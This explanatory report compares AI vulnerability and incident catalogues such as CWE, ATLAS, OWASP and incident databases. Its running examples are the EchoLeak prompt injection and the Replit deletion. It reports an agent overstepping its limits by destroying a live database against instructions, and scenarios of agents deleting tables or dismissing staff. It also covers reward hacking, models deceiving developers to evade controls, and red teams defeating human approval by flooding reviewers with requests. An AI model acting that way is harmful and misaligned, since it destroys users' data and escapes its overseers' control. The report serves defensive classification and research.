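CWE-1434 concerns settings such as temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Suppose a coding assistant is choosing between a real software package and an invented one, and the model scores the real one higher by 3. At temperature T, the chance of the invented package is

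1 / (1 + e^(3/T))

This gives about 5% at a temperature of 1, 12% at 1.5, and less than one in a million at 0.2. CWE's *Insecure Setting of Generative AI/ML Model Inference Parameters* explains that an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. CWE suggests a low temperature and a separate check that the package exists and comes from a trusted source. The check is the better protection, because lowering the temperature makes the mistake more likely if the model scores the invented package higher than the real one.

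The entry for CWE-1434 wrongly says that these settings affect the learning rate and can stop training from succeeding. They apply only when someone uses the finished model. CWE knew of no clear CVE example when it published the entry in September 2025. It suggests that reports may describe the harmful result and leave out the setting that contributed to it.

CWE's *News & Events* (2026) announced version 5.0, which lists 956 weaknesses, on 28 October 2026. Entries can now refer to AI-specific stages, such as training, fine-tuning and prompting, when they explain how a weakness arises or how to detect it. This should make the advice easier to apply, because advice about "implementation" doesn't help a developer much if the problem came from the training data.

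### Attack or weakness?

According to the notes to CWE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, it is still difficult to distinguish common attacks on AI from the weaknesses they exploit. CWE attributes this partly to research that has concentrated on attacks and on how AI systems work. The distinction matters for prevention because, to fix a product, a developer has to know which mistake made the attack possible.

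In prompt injection, for example, the same planted instruction might do harm because the product runs the model's output as code, because an agent has more privileges than it needs, or because nobody checks permissions. Each of these is an ordinary weakness with its own CWE entry and remedy. The entry for unnecessary privileges lists "Excessive Agency", OWASP's name for the risk, as an alternative term.

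CWE classifies prompt injection inconsistently. CWE-1427 lists it as an alternative name, which makes it a weakness. The April 2025 text of CWE-1426 describes it as an attack that works against many weaknesses, and recommends CWE-77, the general entry for command injection, in most cases. CWE-1039 describes jailbreaks as prompt injection, but under the guidance for CWE-1427, jailbreaks may need a different entry.

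The same guidance says that indirect prompt injection may also have a different root cause: the product used sources it should not have trusted. EchoLeak might therefore not belong under CWE-1427. The catalogue had no obviously better entry than the broader injection one Microsoft chose, although that choice looks vague.

### How many CVE records concern AI?

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. In the system's "actor-critic" design, one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. The system then matched the adversarial group to the classes in NIST's 2025 taxonomy.

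| Group | Share of records | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All relevant to AI | 1.57% | 2,010 |

The supply-chain group, which consists of traditional vulnerabilities in the software around AI, makes up two thirds of the AI total. This seems to support the CVE working group's view that most problems are in applications, but the evidence is partly circular. If CNAs assign numbers mainly to flaws in applications and frameworks, the records will contain mainly those flaws, however many problems the models have.

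With groups this small, even rare classification errors matter. If the system wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in the adversarial group, that would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as the group contains. The system could also have missed real cases, since a one-sentence description may not mention that a product uses AI. For this reason, Maugeri recommends adding the full security advisories to the analysis. The study found that disclosures with adversarial implications had increased since 2024, while some of NIST's classes remained underrepresented.

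Other counts depend on how an AI vulnerability is defined. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* criticises the security company Wallarm for reporting more than 400 AI-related vulnerabilities in 2024, saying that Wallarm counted almost any problem connected with an API, an interface through which programs communicate. Fluency found relatively few that were specific to AI.

Counting by CWE label is no more reliable. In early December 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVE records under CWE-1427. One describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets a user run code with administrator rights. It has no apparent connection to language models, and IBM may have meant CWE-427, which covers programs that look for code in places an attacker can control. EchoLeak is missing from the 32 because Microsoft gave it a different label.

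## Which catalogues cover failures that involve no attacker?

Incident databases and lists of failure modes include failures that involve no attacker. CVE and ATLAS cover the vulnerabilities attackers exploit and the techniques they use. No attacker was involved in July 2025 when a coding agent on Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database after a user gave it a coding task. According to Kumar and colleagues, the agent issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one.

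### Microsoft's 2019 list

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard to cover attacks and accidents in one document. It lists 11 intentional failures, which involve an attacker, and six unintended ones, in which a system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The intentional failures largely match NIST's classes of attack, such as poisoning and membership inference.

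| Unintended failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system trained with rewards earns them in a way its designers did not intend |
| Side effects | The system damages its surroundings while pursuing its goal |
| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in testing, and the system can't adapt |
| Natural adversarial examples | An input that nobody has altered fools the system |
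| Common corruption | Tilted, zoomed or noisy images confuse the system |
| Incomplete testing | The developer never tested the system under realistic conditions |

In one experiment on distributional shift, programs that had learned to avoid lava in a simulated world failed to avoid it after researchers moved it slightly. The example of incomplete testing is a stop sign that the wind has knocked over, which a self-driving car is more likely to encounter than a sign that an attacker has subtly altered.

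The team drafted the list in 2018 and revised it after studying how Microsoft's own staff, 23 outside partners, standards organisations and governments would use it. Microsoft then gave its machine learning engineers a guide to likely threats and its security responders a standard way to classify flaws, but both tools mainly deal with the half of the list that covers attacks.

The closest match to the Replit deletion is "side effects", but the list defines that failure only for systems trained through rewards (reinforcement learning). Its example is a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box. A developer of coding agents could easily have read it and seen no connection.

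### Microsoft's taxonomy for agents

Microsoft published a taxonomy for agents in April 2025. Bryan, Severi and colleagues, in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, sorted 27 failure modes by whether they were new with agents and whether they concerned safety or security:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 4, including an organisation losing know-how because it delegates too much | 6, including an attacker impersonating an agent |
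| Already known, but more serious in agents | 7, including hallucinations and misinterpreted instructions | 10, including indirect prompt injection, memory poisoning and excessive agency |

Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) explains how the company derived the list. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own products to find flaws, catalogued the failures it had found in the company's agents. Other Microsoft teams checked and refined the list, and the red team interviewed outside agent developers.

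Microsoft separates safety failures from security failures by their effect, so some accidents are in the security column. Security failures damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, while safety failures typically harm users or society. Excessive agency is in the security column, but Bryan and colleagues illustrate it with an accident in which a manager asks an agent for advice about an underperforming employee and the agent, which has full access to the personnel system, dismisses the employee.

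Two of the safety scenarios involve an agent deleting data. In one, an agent must keep adding entries to a database that is running out of space, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room. In the other, a user discussing a single record tells the agent to "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table.

Microsoft therefore described something close to the Replit failure three months before it happened. The match isn't exact, because the agents in Microsoft's two scenarios misjudge what their users want, whereas the Replit agent had reportedly been told repeatedly to change nothing. Still, the taxonomy's advice to use fixed rules to limit an agent's tools and data would have been relevant to all three cases.

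The next version concentrated on attacks. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), published in June, added seven failure modes:

- compromised tools, plug-ins and other outside components
- goal hijacking
- agents that claim a false identity or more permissions than they have
- instructions hidden in what an agent sees on a screen
- misleading data planted early in a long session
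- abuse of the protocols that connect models to tools
- disclosure of how the agent works internally

The first six are attacks, and the seventh mainly helps attackers. This follows from Microsoft's evidence. The company described the first version as largely forward-looking and based the update on 12 months of red teaming. A red team imitates attackers, so it will mostly find what attackers could do and is less likely to discover that an agent left alone with an ordinary task will delete a database.

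One of the red team's findings does apply to accidents. The team got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, partly by sending people so many requests that they stopped reading them. A reviewer who has stopped reading requests would probably approve a mistaken deletion as readily as a malicious one.

Microsoft reports that the exercises also disproved some of the first version's predictions, but its announcement doesn't name them. Knowing which predicted failures didn't occur would help developers choose what to test.

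### Failures in teams of agents

Some products divide a task among several agents, so that one writes code, for example, and another checks it. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from 2025, covers the ways such teams fail without any attacker. It has 14 failure modes in three categories:

- Faults in the system's design, such as an agent that repeats steps or doesn't know when to stop.
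- Breakdowns between agents, such as one that withholds information or ignores what another has told it.
- Poor checking, such as accepting a result that nobody has properly verified.

The researchers who built MAST worked from about 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did during a task. To test whether people could apply the categories consistently, three annotators independently labelled 15 traces. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

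κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of labels on which the annotators agreed and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they would agree on 50% of labels by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%. That is high, but some of the 14 failure modes may have occurred only once or twice in such a small sample, so kappa is weak evidence of how reliably people can recognise the rare ones.

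A larger study gives an idea of how many traces a taxonomy needs. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 specific labels. Its authors then drew random samples to see how much of the scheme each would have revealed:

| Traces sampled | Broad and narrower categories found | Specific labels found |
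|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 80.8% |
| 200 | All | 91.9% |
| 500 | All | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | All | 99.2% |

The labels that took longest to appear included sycophancy (agreeing too readily) and refusing to revise an answer. MAST's roughly 150 traces were therefore probably enough to find the main categories but too few to find every rare failure. Even this estimate may be too optimistic, because the study measured how quickly existing labels appeared in samples, and noticing a new kind of failure is harder.

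Under MAST, a run fails if the agents don't achieve the task's objective. Many such failures harm nobody. An agent can also do serious damage while completing its task, so a team that used only MAST could count a destructive run as a success.

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that builds a separate taxonomy for each system from that system's own traces. It groups failures by where a developer would have to intervene: in the software that coordinates the agents, in the role of one agent, or in the agents' knowledge of the subject. A taxonomy fitted to one system should be more useful to its developer than a general list, but other developers can learn less from it.

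### How the incident databases work

Incident databases record events. The AI Incident Database, for example, groups press articles and other reports under the incident they describe. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that punctured a can of bear repellent in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey. The accident put 24 workers in hospital, and at least two reports describe it. Editors file later events with similar causes and harms as "variants" of the original incident.

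*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that the AI Incident Database's editors created a separate category for "issues" because their review queue had filled up with submissions about risks that had not led to any event. The editors record publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether every claim is true, according to the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

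The OECD's monitor finds events by automatically grouping news stories. It separates incidents, in which harm occurred, from hazards. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines hazards as events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published research, so its entries describe things that could happen. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts incidents from the AI Incident Database into the repository's categories. This makes the incidents easier to analyse, but adding the tracker's count to the database's would count the same events twice.

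The share of incidents that involve bad intentions depends heavily on the kind of AI. When labellers applied an early set of categories to part of the AI Incident Database, they marked 72 incidents as accidents. Of all the incidents they labelled, they judged that 41 had caused harm and 15 were near misses, and they couldn't tell for another 44. By contrast, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) found that malicious use was common among 499 incidents involving generative AI.

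Li and colleagues took their incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, both of which people curate by hand. They left out the OECD's monitor because it gathers entries automatically and defines incidents more broadly. When a report didn't establish whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst plausible outcome. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong. Their harm figures are therefore partly estimates of what could have happened.

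### Sorting incidents by cause and by harm

Some schemes sort incidents by cause, and others by the harm done. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed the Goals, Methods and Failures scheme. It records what the system was for, how its developers built it, and the technical cause of the failure. One such cause is "concept drift", meaning the world has changed since the system was trained. Each label is marked as either "known" or only "potential".

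MIT's causal taxonomy classifies events by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether they were intended, and whether they happened before or after deployment. MIT's domain taxonomy sorts incidents by type of harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The fourth scheme comes from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also separates harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur.

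An analyst might apply the four schemes to the Replit deletion like this:

| Scheme | Sorts by | Possible classification |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | Cause | Goal: writing software. Method: language model. Cause: "potential" at best |
| MIT causal | Cause | An AI did it, unintentionally, after deployment |
| CSET | Harm | Tangible harm that occurred, probably financial loss |
| MIT domain | Harm | A failure or limitation of an AI system |

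None of these would help another developer much. The same MIT causal labels would apply to a chatbot that gave someone the wrong train time. Goals, Methods and Failures comes closest to helping with prevention, but it requires a technical cause, which press reports rarely establish.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that this is a general problem. Public databases rely on public information, which usually excludes an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The paper proposes looking for three types of cause, which in the Replit case might have included poor coordinating software (a system factor), access to the live database (a contextual factor) and a misreading of the instruction to change nothing (a cognitive error). Replit's logs might show which of these played a part, but a newspaper article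 probably can't.

Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, note that the AI Incident Database hosts several of these schemes but has not applied any of them to all its incidents. They see no harm in having several, since people use each to answer a different question. They worry more about competing definitions of an incident, because a legal definition determines what companies must report.

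### What counts as an incident?

No agreed definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The main disagreement is over whether harm must have occurred. Replit and EchoLeak show how much the answer matters:

| Definition | What counts | Replit deletion | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: "incident" | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment | Yes | Debatable |
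| OECD: "incident" | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, or property, communities or the environment | Probably | No, but probably a hazard |
| EU AI Act: "serious incident" | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Only if the lost data counts as serious harm to property | Probably not |
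| California's SB 53: "critical safety incident" | Four kinds of extreme event involving the most advanced models | No | No |

The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses and most minor harm. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. That duty applies to high-risk systems. A general coding agent is probably not one, so the Act might not require a report on a case like Replit's even if the damage were serious.

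SB 53 is narrower still. Its first category is unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their theft or alteration, if this leads to death or injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and the third is loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

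This fourth category is unusual because the law requires developers to report a near miss even when no outside attacker is involved. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. An earlier version tied incidents to much larger harms, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

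All these definitions also make slow harm hard to record. Li and colleagues point out that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition requires it to be "sudden". If people gradually lose a skill because they rely on AI for it, there may be no single event to record.

### The Agent Incident Registry

The Agent Incident Registry, which Kumar and colleagues released in September 2026, is more specialised than the general databases, covering AI agents, robots and other machines that act autonomously. It classifies each of its 487 records by what the system could do, what set off the event, who or what acted, and whether harm resulted. Every record needs a source that the team could retrieve and a quotation that supports it. The team set aside another 52 leads because they had no such source.

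| How the event became public | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that a finder disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Safety failures with no attacker make up 19% of the records but 47% of those with realised harm. This is partly because the registry includes 44 records of physical machines running on non-generative AI, 43 of which involved harm. But even among records in which a generative system itself acted, 34 of the 81 cases of realised harm (42%) had no attacker.

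Figures from such a collection can easily mislead. Among generative systems that acted, 8% of the records for simple assistants involved realised harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. Autonomy may be dangerous, but this gap does not establish that, because most of the assistant records are flaws that researchers reported before anyone suffered harm, whereas more than half of the records for fully autonomous systems come from real attacks and accidents. When the team adjusted the full catalogue for this difference, the shares became 42% and 45%.

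A single prolific source can have a similar effect. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the group of generative systems that acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. Excluding them raises the share of the group's records that involved realised harm from 24% to 31%.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the registry's records with OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. They matched 451 records to at least one risk and marked the other 36 as outside the list's scope, mainly because they concerned machines without generative AI. Many records match several risks, with an average of 2.14. Under the registry's rules, the Replit deletion would plausibly fall under tool misuse, because the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely, and perhaps also under rogue agents, because it went beyond what the user had authorised.

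OWASP's categories can accommodate accidents, which is encouraging, but the complete match is weak evidence that the list leaves nothing out. The registry's creators wrote the matching rules themselves, and 175 of the 451 records got their categories from those rules alone. Almost any misbehaviour can also fit broad categories such as "rogue agents".

One person made or settled the original labels, and a second person could see them while checking them, so the team couldn't measure how far two people would agree independently. For 390 records, the sources don't show how any safeguards performed. The team searched in English. It also excluded several types of case, including biased decisions by systems that don't generate content, so the registry isn't a guide to discrimination.

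The authors also have a commercial interest, because their employer sells security products for agents and gains if agents look dangerous. They acknowledge that working there could have affected what they collected and how they labelled it. But they repeatedly warn readers not to treat their counts as measures of risk, and accidents aren't an obvious selling point for products that stop attackers. They had planned a correction process independent of their employer, but it wasn't yet running when they froze the data on 5 September.

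### What the InjecAgent benchmark leaves out

Kumar and colleagues used the registry to check what InjecAgent covers. This well-known benchmark from 2024 measures whether an agent follows malicious instructions that arrive in the output of its tools. Its 1,054 cases combine 17 tools with 62 attacks. An attacker triggers every case, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database during ordinary work.

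The audit also found that InjecAgent covers only three of the registry's twelve types of system. It has 434 cases for office assistants, 434 for browser agents and 186 for coding agents. This result is less firm because InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic test environment and the team had to decide which real products its tools most resembled.

InjecAgent leaves out accidents because it was designed to test indirect prompt injection. However, a company could mistake a good score for evidence that its agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for accidents by varying an agent's workload, its permissions and the state of the system it works on, and by checking how it recovers from problems, all without malicious input.

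The audit covered only one benchmark, so the gap across all tests of agents may be smaller. AgentDojo, for example, has 97 harmless tasks alongside its 629 security cases, and it checks the state of the environment after the agent has acted. A developer could use those tasks to look for accidental damage, provided the checks detect unwanted changes as well as task completion.

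## Do the catalogues classify the same flaw in the same way?

Mostly they don't. Almost every catalogue labels EchoLeak differently, but most of the labels are compatible because the catalogues sort flaws by different criteria. The disagreements are more serious when people apply the same scheme or word and reach different answers.

### EchoLeak in six schemes

MITRE, Microsoft and the creators of the Agent Incident Registry have each published a classification of EchoLeak. The classification under OWASP's LLM list comes from *OWASP LLM Top 10 Vulnerabilities*, a guide by the security company DeepStrike, which gives EchoLeak as an example of prompt injection. The entries marked "author's own" are based on NIST's and OWASP's definitions.

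| Scheme | Label for EchoLeak | Who assigned it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection; compromising connected resources | Author's own |
| MITRE ATLAS | Twelve steps, including "LLM Prompt Injection: Triggered"; type "Exercise" | MITRE |
| OWASP LLM list | Prompt injection | DeepStrike |
| OWASP agentic list | Agent goal hijack; arguably also memory and context poisoning | Author's own |
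| CWE | CWE-74, injection | Microsoft |
| Agent Incident Registry | Demonstrated; system acting as an "assistant" | Kumar and colleagues |

Developers, defenders and regulators can learn different things from these labels:

| Scheme | Developer | Defender | Regulator | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Outside text is a route of attack with no complete defence | The attacker's goal was private data | A defined term to use in rules | Copilot's particular mistakes |
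| ATLAS | Points where a safeguard could have broken the chain | What to look for at each step | Researchers did it, not criminals | How often attackers use the method |
| OWASP LLM list | Limit what a fooled model can do | A reason to deal with this early | Little | How the data got out |
| OWASP agentic list | An email can redirect an assistant's task | Check what the assistant reads and stores | Little | Whether anyone suffered harm |
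| CWE | The product passed on outside input without making it safe | Little | Little | That a language model was involved |
| Agent Incident Registry | How independently the system acted | No sign of harm to customers so far | The same | How to fix the flaw |

The CWE label is probably the least useful of the six to a developer, even though CWE's main purpose is prevention. CWE-74 also covers SQL injection, so nobody could tell from the label that EchoLeak involved AI.

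### Why the labels differ

Some of the differences arise because the catalogues count different things. MITRE split EchoLeak into twelve steps, Ravia counted three vulnerabilities in the main chain, and Microsoft assigned one CVE number. All three counts can be right, but adding up entries from different catalogues would give a meaningless total.

Catalogues also differ in how finely they divide the same kind of flaw. NIST has one class for indirect prompt injection, while ATLAS separates indirect from triggered injection. An analyst can easily convert a fine category to a coarse one, but can't recover the detail from the coarse label alone.

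Categories overlap too. The attacker's email became part of the material that Copilot searches. NIST would call this indirect prompt injection, but under the draft European standard or OWASP's LLM list it could also be data poisoning. MITRE records both an injection and a poisoning step. Overlap is common even within a single list. Kumar and colleagues gave more than one of OWASP's agentic codes to 350 (78%) of the 451 records they could match.

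Finally, some labels name a flaw's cause and others name its effect. EchoLeak's CVE record, as GCVE reproduces it, contains both. The title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability", names the effect, while the summary begins with the cause, "Ai command injection". Someone classifying the flaw by its title would probably choose OWASP's second risk, sensitive information disclosure, and someone going by the summary would probably choose the first, prompt injection.

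### Do people apply one scheme consistently?

Catalogues that use the same classification scheme can still label the same flaw differently. Microsoft originally filed EchoLeak under CWE-77, the general entry for command injection. It switched to the broader CWE-74 on 20 February 2026, according to the change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a mirror of the record. The flaw itself hadn't changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy from Spain's national cybersecurity institute last modified in August 2025, has the old label. Two people counting command injection flaws could therefore get different totals depending on which copy they used.

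The severity scores show how much a small disagreement can matter. Microsoft and the NVD used the same formula and disagreed on only two of its eight inputs:

| Damage spreads? | Attacker can alter data? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.5 (the NVD's score) |
| No | Slightly | 8.2 |
| Yes | No | 8.6 |
| Yes | Slightly | 9.3 (Microsoft's score) |

"Critical" starts at 9.0, so neither judgement alone would have made EchoLeak critical.

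MITRE's own labels are not fully consistent either. Its case study of EchoLeak labels the step where Copilot retrieves the email as triggered injection. A month later, MITRE added a case in which researchers attacked Google's Gemini assistant through calendar invitations. There, it labels the equivalent step as indirect injection: the user asks about upcoming events and Gemini retrieves the planted text. It applies "triggered" only to a later step, when the user types something like "Thanks" and sets off the stored instructions. By that reading, EchoLeak should be indirect. Anyone searching ATLAS for the indirect injection sub-technique would miss one of the best-known examples.

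The catalogues use the word "incident" even less consistently. In January 2026 a researcher published a booby-trapped add-on for the agent ClawdBot, now called OpenClaw. Sixteen users downloaded and ran it within eight hours, and the researcher used the access only to warn them. MITRE classes this as an "exercise". Kumar and colleagues count what appears to be the same event as realised harm, because an outsider's code ran on users' machines without their consent.

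In the reverse case, someone slipped instructions to delete users' files into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant Q, but a syntax error kept the instructions from running and no customer was affected. MITRE calls this an "incident" because the attacker was real. Anyone who counts ATLAS's incidents as cases of harm would therefore include this failed attack and leave out code that ran on strangers' computers.

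*Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an entry in the OECD's monitor, labels a different Copilot flaw an "AI incident". According to the monitor's AI-generated explanation, the press coverage was about the flaw and its implications. If nobody suffered harm, the flaw would be a hazard rather than an incident under the OECD's definition.

Such choices can change a statistic. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of their 487 records as debatable on whether the agent itself acted or was only a target or an adviser. Under the labels they chose, 124 of the 380 records in which the agent acted involved realised harm, or 33%. Leaving out the debatable records barely changes the share (100 of 315, or 32%). If every debatable record with harm were moved out of the group and every one without harm were moved in, the share would fall to 27%. The opposite choices would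 raise it to 42%. Real disagreements are unlikely to all shift the share in the same direction, so the uncertainty is probably much smaller than this range.

None of this measures how often two people would independently give an AI flaw the same CWE or ATLAS label. MAST's annotators reached an encouraging agreement of 0.88, but they labelled just 15 traces and used a scheme their own project had designed. In a better test, analysts from different companies would label the same hundred flaws using only the published definitions. The test should score broad and narrow categories separately, because the EchoLeak case suggests that people agree on "prompt injection" much more readily than on its subtypes.

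### Empty fields

Consistent labels are of little use if most entries lack them. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all entries in the AI Incident Database have basic facts such as a title, a date and the organisation involved. Most reports lack the optional labels for type of harm, failure mode and attacker's intent, so a count of labelled incidents includes only those the labellers happened to reach.

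Kumar and colleagues compared their own incident registry with four general collections: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and MIT's tracker. They checked whether the core format of each consistently required the details that matter for agents, including the agent's role, its autonomy, its tools, how the event began and whether any safeguard worked. None of the four did, although the AI Incident Database has optional fields for autonomy and causes. The comparison favours their own registry because they built it to require these details.

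The registry requires an entry for the level of access an agent's tools had, but it is "unknown" in all 487 records. The level of access may be the most important detail for a developer trying to prevent another Replit deletion. Changing the taxonomy would not help, because the public sources don't contain this information.

### Comparable over time, or up to date?

An analyst who classified EchoLeak in June 2025 could not have chosen "triggered" injection, because MITRE did not add that sub-technique until the autumn. The addition makes cases from 2024 and 2026 harder to compare, but it gives defenders an entry for instructions that wait for a particular event.

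Sidhu and colleagues describe the opposite danger. A scheme based on technical methods and designed before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". The Agent Incident Registry is new but has a similar problem. It sorts events into eight families by how they begin, and 113 of its 487 records (23%) are under "other".

Categories of harm will probably stay useful longer than categories of method, because "death" and "financial loss" will mean much the same in 2036 and "RAG poisoning" may not. A regulator tracking trends over a decade should therefore rely mainly on categories of harm, but a developer choosing safeguards needs the technical categories even if they change every year.

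Catalogues can also reduce the conflict by keeping the evidence separate from the label. Kumar and colleagues never reuse an identifier, keep the original description of how each event began alongside its broad family, and record the reason for every OWASP code. Later analysts can then reclassify old records under a new scheme. This takes work, and it fails when the original description has too little detail, as with EchoLeak's one-sentence CVE record.

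### One scheme or several?

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) argues for a single scheme because ATLAS, OWASP's list and the AI Incident Database each give only a partial view. This leaves organisations with no standard way to judge, for example, whether a chatbot's false statements are more dangerous than a recommendation system whose accuracy is slipping. The proposed scheme draws on more than 1,200 incidents and has seven domains, 29 groups of vulnerabilities and over 120 specific types of failure. Each problem gets a score based on its likelihood and impact, and the user then adjusts that score for factors such as the setting, the applicable rules and the safeguards in place.

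A company with a limited budget has to compare unlike problems, and a government can't add up reports that use incompatible categories. But the 29 groups mix causes with effects, ranging from faulty inputs to breaches of rules and harms after release, and EchoLeak could again fit several. It is also unclear where reliable likelihoods would come from, since an archive of failures doesn't show how many similar systems ran without failing. Muhammad and colleagues present the scoring system for ordinary vulnerabilities as a model, but EchoLeak received both 7.5 and 9.3 under that system.

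The tables above support Sidhu and colleagues' view that several taxonomies can usefully coexist. Regulators can use the registry's labels to distinguish harm from demonstration, and defenders can see the steps of the attack in ATLAS. If everyone had to use only one of them, either regulators or defenders would lose that information.

Legal definitions are different, because a company either has to report an event or it doesn't. The rules also need a common unit for counting. Suppose criminals had used EchoLeak against 50 of Microsoft's customers. That could count as one incident, because there was one flaw in one service, or as 50, because there were 50 victims. Sidhu and colleagues list this counting question as an open problem. The registry would normally create one record for the whole campaign, while a regulator who counted victims would report 50.

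It would probably be best for every report to include the same basic facts, which security teams, researchers and regulators could each sort into their own categories. These facts would include what the system was, what it could do, what set off the event, who was harmed and how badly. Sidhu and colleagues cite a proposal by Dixon and Frase for standard components of this kind in incident reports. Governments would also agree on which events companies must report.

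### What crosswalks can repair

A crosswalk helps someone who knows one catalogue find the matching entries in another. OWASP's 2026 LLM list includes references to NIST, ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list, according to an OWASP statement that ReversingLabs quotes. A developer who starts from "prompt injection" can follow those references to ATLAS for the steps of real attacks and to CWE for the design mistake.

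Translating a CWE label into an OWASP risk is harder than the reverse. CWE-74 covers many flaws that have nothing to do with AI, so someone has to read about the flaw itself to choose the right OWASP risk. Errors also build up when people chain crosswalks. If each of two crosswalks gives the right label for 90% of records, and their errors are independent, both labels are right for only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of records. A crosswalk also goes out of date when either catalogue changes, and it can't fill in a missing fact or settle whether "incident" requires harm.

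A shared identifier avoids some of these problems. MITRE's case study of EchoLeak cites CVE-2025-32711, and so does Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), an article archived in the AI Incident Database. Anyone can connect the two without agreeing on what kind of flaw EchoLeak was. Accidents such as the Replit deletion usually have no CVE number, so people have to match accounts of them by hand. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicates by comparing identifiers, sources, quotations, dates and titles, and a person reviewed every proposed match.

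## Who maintains the catalogues, and can they keep pace?

Every catalogue that a crosswalk connects has its own editors, budget and timetable. The six most important ones for AI work like this:

| Catalogue | Who decides on an entry | How often it changes | Who pays | Outdated or mistaken entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 100-2 | NIST and its co-authors | Final editions in January 2024 and March 2025 | US government | A new edition replaces the whole text |
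| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE, partly from outside submissions | Monthly in 2026 | MITRE and partner organisations | MITRE edits or renames them |
| CWE | MITRE's content team, advised by working groups | Every few months | CISA | MITRE marks them as deprecated and keeps the number |
| CVE | Usually the CNA responsible for the product | Daily | CISA | The CNA corrects the record, or rejects it and retires the number |
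| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Project leaders, after a vote | Editions in 2023, November 2024 and August 2026 | Sponsors and members | They drop off the list or merge with others in the next edition |
| AI Incident Database | Its editors | Continually | Grants and donations | Editors correct them or add later reports |

Some entries go out of date much faster than others. A CVE record about a flaw that a company fixed in 2009 is still correct, because it describes particular versions of a product. NIST's account of a defence becomes wrong as soon as someone defeats that defence, and readers may not find out until the next edition.

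### How CWE-1427 became an entry

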